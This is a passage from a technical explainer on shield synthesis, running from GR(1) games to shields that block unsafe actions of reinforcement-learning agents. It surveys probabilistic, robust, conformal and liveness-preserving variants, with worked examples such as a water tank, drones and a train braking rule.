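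The 2017 method replaces the counter with a bit that records whether the shield is recovering, and searches for a strategy that ends recovery infinitely often. This makes the goal a Büchi (GF) condition instead of a safety condition. When a winning strategy exists, it gives the smallest k directly, without trying successive values. For the three AMBA sets that had timed out, the tool found admissible shields in 45, 98 and 432 seconds.

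The journal version also introduced preemptive shields, which are closer to Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor. A preemptive shield gives a human operator a list of safe actions before the operator chooses. In state q with input i, the list is { a : δ(q, i, a) is in W }, where W is the winning region. The shield never has to interpret a wrong output, so its construction needs no subsets. The group tried preemptive shields in a drone simulator with rules such as "leave a restricted zone within two steps". The display also showed the operator which rules excluded an action.

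### What shields inherited from GR(1)

The 2015 shields reuse the two-player game in which the environment moves first, the BDD methods for solving it, the conversion of a strategy into a circuit, and the AMBA guarantees as test cases. They don't need the three nested loops. One can see why from the equation that Bloem and colleagues use to solve GR(1) games:

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (qⱼ ∧ CPre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ CPre(Y) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ CPre(X)) ].

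Set every assumption pᵢ and every guarantee qⱼ to "true". The last term disappears because ¬pᵢ is false. X no longer occurs, so the innermost loop does nothing. The equations for all the guarantees are now the same, and a single set Z is enough:

Z = μY. [ CPre(Z) ∨ CPre(Y) ].

Y starts empty, so its first layer is CPre(Z). The next layer could add only CPre(CPre(Z)). But Z starts with all states and shrinks, so CPre(Z) always lies inside Z, and CPre of a smaller set cannot contain anything new. The loop over Y therefore stops at CPre(Z), which leaves

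νZ. CPre(Z).

This is the greatest fixpoint of CPre. It is computed as in the safety-game algorithm, except that the rules of a GR(1) game forbid unsafe moves, whereas the safety-game algorithm removes unsafe states in each round. In the earlier example with r0, r1 and rx, if the rules forbid the system from moving into rx, the first round already gives the winning region {r0}.

A safety game is a GR(1) game in which nothing has to happen infinitely often. The 2015 method solves its game with the standard safety algorithm and doesn't use the liveness part of GR(1).

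Bloem and colleagues returned to liveness in 2017, because a shield can violate a liveness property that the design satisfies. Suppose, for example, that an arbiter repeatedly makes the mistake of granting two resources at once. A shield that always cancels the grant for resource 1 enforces safety, but nobody ever gets resource 1. The group therefore required that if the design's outputs satisfy all the liveness properties, the shield's outputs must satisfy them too, which is a condition of exactly the GR(1) form. The shield must also end its recovery periods infinitely often. The two conditions together go beyond GR(1), so the group reduced the problem to a Streett game, which is more general. They reported no experiments with this variant.

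## How do shields keep a learning agent safe, and what can they guarantee?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for picking actions, that should earn as much reward as possible in the long run. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state will be s′. The agent doesn't know these probabilities in advance.

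Exploration is unsafe because the agent learns what an action does by trying it. A designer can penalise crashes, but the agent has to crash before it can learn from the penalty, and it may still crash after training. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues list two alternatives to penalties: adding a separate cost function as a constraint, and shielding, which blocks unsafe actions at runtime.

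The 2015 hardware shields needed no model of the outside world, because the properties they enforced concerned only a circuit's inputs and outputs. But a learning agent usually acts on something physical. If a car is heading for a cliff, a shield has to start braking long before the edge, so its designers need to know roughly how the car moves.

### From a safety automaton to a list of actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) builds the shield from two automata. One is a safety automaton like the traffic light's, except that it reads the agent's observations and actions. The other is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse finite description of what can happen next. It contains no probabilities, and it must allow everything the real MDP can do, though it may allow more.

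The product of the two automata is a safety game. As with the preemptive shields for drone operators, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the play in the winning region. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts as a win for the system. The algorithm needs this convention because no strategy could cope with arbitrary behaviour, but as a result the shield guarantees nothing in such a case.

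A shield for a hot-water tank has to plan several seconds ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and 99 is the highest permitted level. When the water gets low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it earlier could empty the tank before the valve may open again. The agent is free to learn the most energy-efficient behaviour within these limits.

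### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield that lists the safe actions in advance is a preemptive shield, or pre-shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a post-posed shield, or post-shield, which corrects the agent's choice afterwards, as the 2015 hardware shields did. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shields work with any agent, including one that has finished training, but they complicate learning because, when the shield replaces an action, the reward comes from one the agent didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalising the rejected action or giving it the reward of its replacement. They also let the agent rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

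The shield has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested what happens without it in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents that had never had one. This happened even when the agents had received negative rewards for blocked actions.

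The order of moves also needs care. In the 2017 game the environment moves first, as in the hardware papers, by supplying the current observation. In the 2025 version the agent commits to an action and the environment then decides where it leads. The controllable predecessor becomes

CPre(S) = { s : there is an action a such that, for every response e, δ(s, a, e) is in S }.

The requirement has changed from "for every input there is an output" to "there is an output that works for every input", which is harder to satisfy. For example, a system can copy an input only if it sees the input first. Similarly, a drone that must lean left or right before it feels a gust can't be sure of leaning the correct way. The 2017 agent is no better off, because it sees the consequence of its action only in the next round's observation.

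### Does the agent still learn?

Many learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that an MDP combined with a shield is again an MDP, with extra state for the shield's memory and with the unsafe actions removed or redirected. With a shield, these algorithms therefore still converge to the best policy it permits.

The argument requires that the agent can observe both the environment's state and the shield's, unless the shield needs no memory of its own. It also requires that the shield not change over time, so if a post-shield picks replacements at random, the probabilities must stay fixed. The argument doesn't cover shields that adapt during training, which some later researchers propose. It also doesn't cover deep neural networks in general, because they lack a convergence guarantee even without a shield.

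The 2018 experiments used small grid worlds. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. A 15×9 grid added a moving opponent. Synthesizing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized when the shield corrected it found the optimal path.

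A simulated car driving around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. For the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing needlessly without divers. This prevented all violations of these two rules and left the score about the same. The agent played from screen images, but the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

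### Two drones, and some wind

The 2025 article describes two newer demonstrations, both with pre-shields. In the first, a delivery drone must avoid buildings and another drone. In the shield's model, the other drone is an adversary trying to collide, so the guarantee holds whatever that drone does. The shielded agent never violated safety and learned the task in a fraction of the time taken by the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward after many collisions.

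In the second demonstration, the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%, and the shield limits the risk of hitting a building within the next 20 steps. Könighofer and colleagues compared risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. The zero-risk shield sent the drone all the way around the buildings, which reduced its reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from them than the unshielded agent flew. Agents with these two shields learned faster and collected more reward than the unshielded and zero-risk agents. The comparison used only one small map.

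### Shields that allow some risk

The second demonstration uses a probabilistic shield. Absolute shields are often impossible: Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, reports that one for the original Pac-Man was not realizable. A probabilistic shield needs an MDP with actual probabilities, at least for the features that matter to safety. Let mₕ(s) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and m₀(s) is 0 for every other state. The risk of an action is then

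risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · mₕ₋₁(s′),

summed over all next states s′, and mₕ(s) is the lowest risk among the actions available in s. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. The horizon h is usually finite because a small unavoidable risk at every step adds up to near-certain failure over an infinite run. If no action meets the threshold, the shield needs a fallback, such as braking or taking the least risky action.

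The definition of mₕ assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. Könighofer and colleagues use a chain of four steps to show how this assumption can cause problems. At each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification permits a total risk of 0.1.

At the first step the shield allows B, because B followed by three A's has a risk of exactly 0.1. If the agent survives, the same calculation allows B again at the second step. An agent that takes B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The threshold limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk of the mission. On a similar chain of 20 steps with a risk of 0.05 each, the total would be 64%.

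The article acknowledges this. A shield could instead track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues consider such shields conservative and hard to compute. Forbidding B outright would work in this example, but in general it leaves agents with no permitted action.

### Why no probabilistic shield is perfect

An absolute shield is both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can have both properties when the permitted risk is strictly between 0 and 1.

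Their proof uses an example with only five states. From the start state, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In each of these it can choose a safe action or an unsafe one that always leads to the bad state. The permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that chooses the unsafe action only in s₁ fails half the time, so it counts as safe, and a maximally permissive shield must allow it. The same is true of a policy that chooses the unsafe action only in s₂. But the shield has information only about the current run, so when the agent chooses the unsafe action in s₁, the shield has no way to determine what the agent would have done in s₂. It therefore has to allow the unsafe action in both states, which also allows a policy that chooses it in both and always fails.

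Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on the paths it did not take, and it steps in once the risk on the observed path exceeds the budget. It allows every safe policy but also some unsafe ones. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It is safe, but in the experiments it blocked about as much as an absolute shield.

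Saturated shields lie between these. They are safe, but can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, such a shield might permit recklessness in s₁ and forbid it in s₂. To approach saturation, Heck and colleagues start from the shield that permits only the safest actions. They then go through choices the agent has made or tried to make, and add each one if the worst policy then allowed still meets the threshold. This process can use old logs or run between training episodes, but updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee.

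In a drone task with a permitted risk of 0.2, the agent failed with probability 0.24, both without a shield and with a common type of probabilistic shield. The shield built from logs lowered this probability to 0.20 and allowed 66% of the agent's choices, compared with 21% for the absolute shield. For an agent that acted at random in the same task, the shield built from logs allowed no more choices than the absolute shield did.

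In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that their shield admits only safe policies and, under certain conditions, every safe policy. This is consistent with the theorem because their agent also divides up a "violation budget" in advance. In the coin-flip example, the agent would have to declare at the start whether to use its whole budget in s₁ or in s₂. This gives the shield the information about the other path that Heck and colleagues' shields lack.

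### What the guarantee depends on

In the abstract of a talk in Trento, *Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bloem suggests that reinforcement learning systems give no guarantees, and he promises shields that ensure correct behaviour even if the system has bugs. The 2025 article he co-wrote makes a more limited claim, that the guarantees "are always relative to the world model". If the model omits something that matters to safety, the shield can't protect against it.

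Nathan Fulton and André Platzer developed a related method independently of Bloem's group, and it has the same dependence. They published it in 2018, and Könighofer and colleagues credit it in their article. Fulton and Platzer use a theorem prover to verify a controller that permits several actions, then let the agent learn within those limits. Their logic handles continuous motion directly, without dividing it into a finite set of states.

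Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a paper that Platzer co-wrote, illustrate the approach with a train that must stop before a point e. The train is at position x with speed v, accelerates at A, brakes at B and makes a decision at least every T seconds. It may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms after x are the distance the train covers while accelerating and the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T one second, the train needs 241 metres of clear track. One proof covers all values, but an expert has to write the model and help with the proof. The proof doesn't apply if the train's brakes are weaker than B.

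Feng and colleagues address the problem of wrong models by replacing fixed quantities with bounds. The shield starts with cautious bounds on, for example, how strongly the brakes respond, and tightens them statistically as measurements arrive. They prove that any state counted as safe still counts as safe after the bounds tighten.

For MDPs, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each transition probability and design the shield for the worst values in those intervals. They set the overall confidence at 95% and drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their shields met the safety threshold in all the test environments, while shields based on single best estimates often missed it when samples were few. They measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, so their theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments. The method also needs a simulator or earlier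 data, and with too few samples the intervals are so wide that no shield exists. Someone still has to decide which features belong in the model, so the method can correct wrong probabilities but can't add a hazard that was left out.

A shield that forbids collisions doesn't help if the camera fails to recognise an obstacle. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a perception network that outputs a set of possible states instead of a single guess. Calibration on known examples ensures that the set contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, and the shield works from that set. This guarantee is local, so the researchers assessed the safety of the whole system separately. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that what an agent perceives in use never exactly matches the data behind the uncertainty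 model, and that calibration can't remove this mismatch.

According to the 2025 article, shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. One remedy is to leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. Another is online shielding, which Könighofer and colleagues proposed for agents that have some time between decisions. While a robot travels down a corridor, the shield analyses only the situations that could arise at the next junction. This analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so the robot must be able to wait. Looking only a short way ahead can also let the robot reach a position where every option is risky.

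Shields are also harder to use because someone has to write a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) says that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning research, mainly because the tools didn't fit researchers' software. The paper's Python library, TempestPy, connects shields to the standard programming interface for training environments. It generates models automatically for some grid worlds, but users with any other environment must still write their own.

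Safety alone does not guarantee liveness, which here means that the agent eventually reaches its goal. A drone can avoid crashing by never taking off, for example. Könighofer and colleagues argue that a shield can at least keep the goal reachable, for instance by stopping the drone from draining its battery too far from its destination. If the agent also continues to try random actions occasionally, it will eventually reach the goal, though perhaps not soon.

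In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use the winning region of a GR(1) game for the same purpose. Their shield blocks any action after which the environment could prevent a liveness goal forever. The goal stays achievable as long as the assumptions about the environment hold, but the shield doesn't force the agent to pursue it.

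Shields can also handle broken assumptions. In one example, a mine pump must run after high water and stay off after a methane reading, because pumping could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, a monitor pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened. If the new specification is unrealizable, the program weakens the guarantees too. In tests on the mine pump and Seaquest, agents with these shields earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the logical rules. But when high water and methane occur together, no pump setting satisfies both original guarantees, so the repair has to give up part of one, and an engineer would want a say in which.
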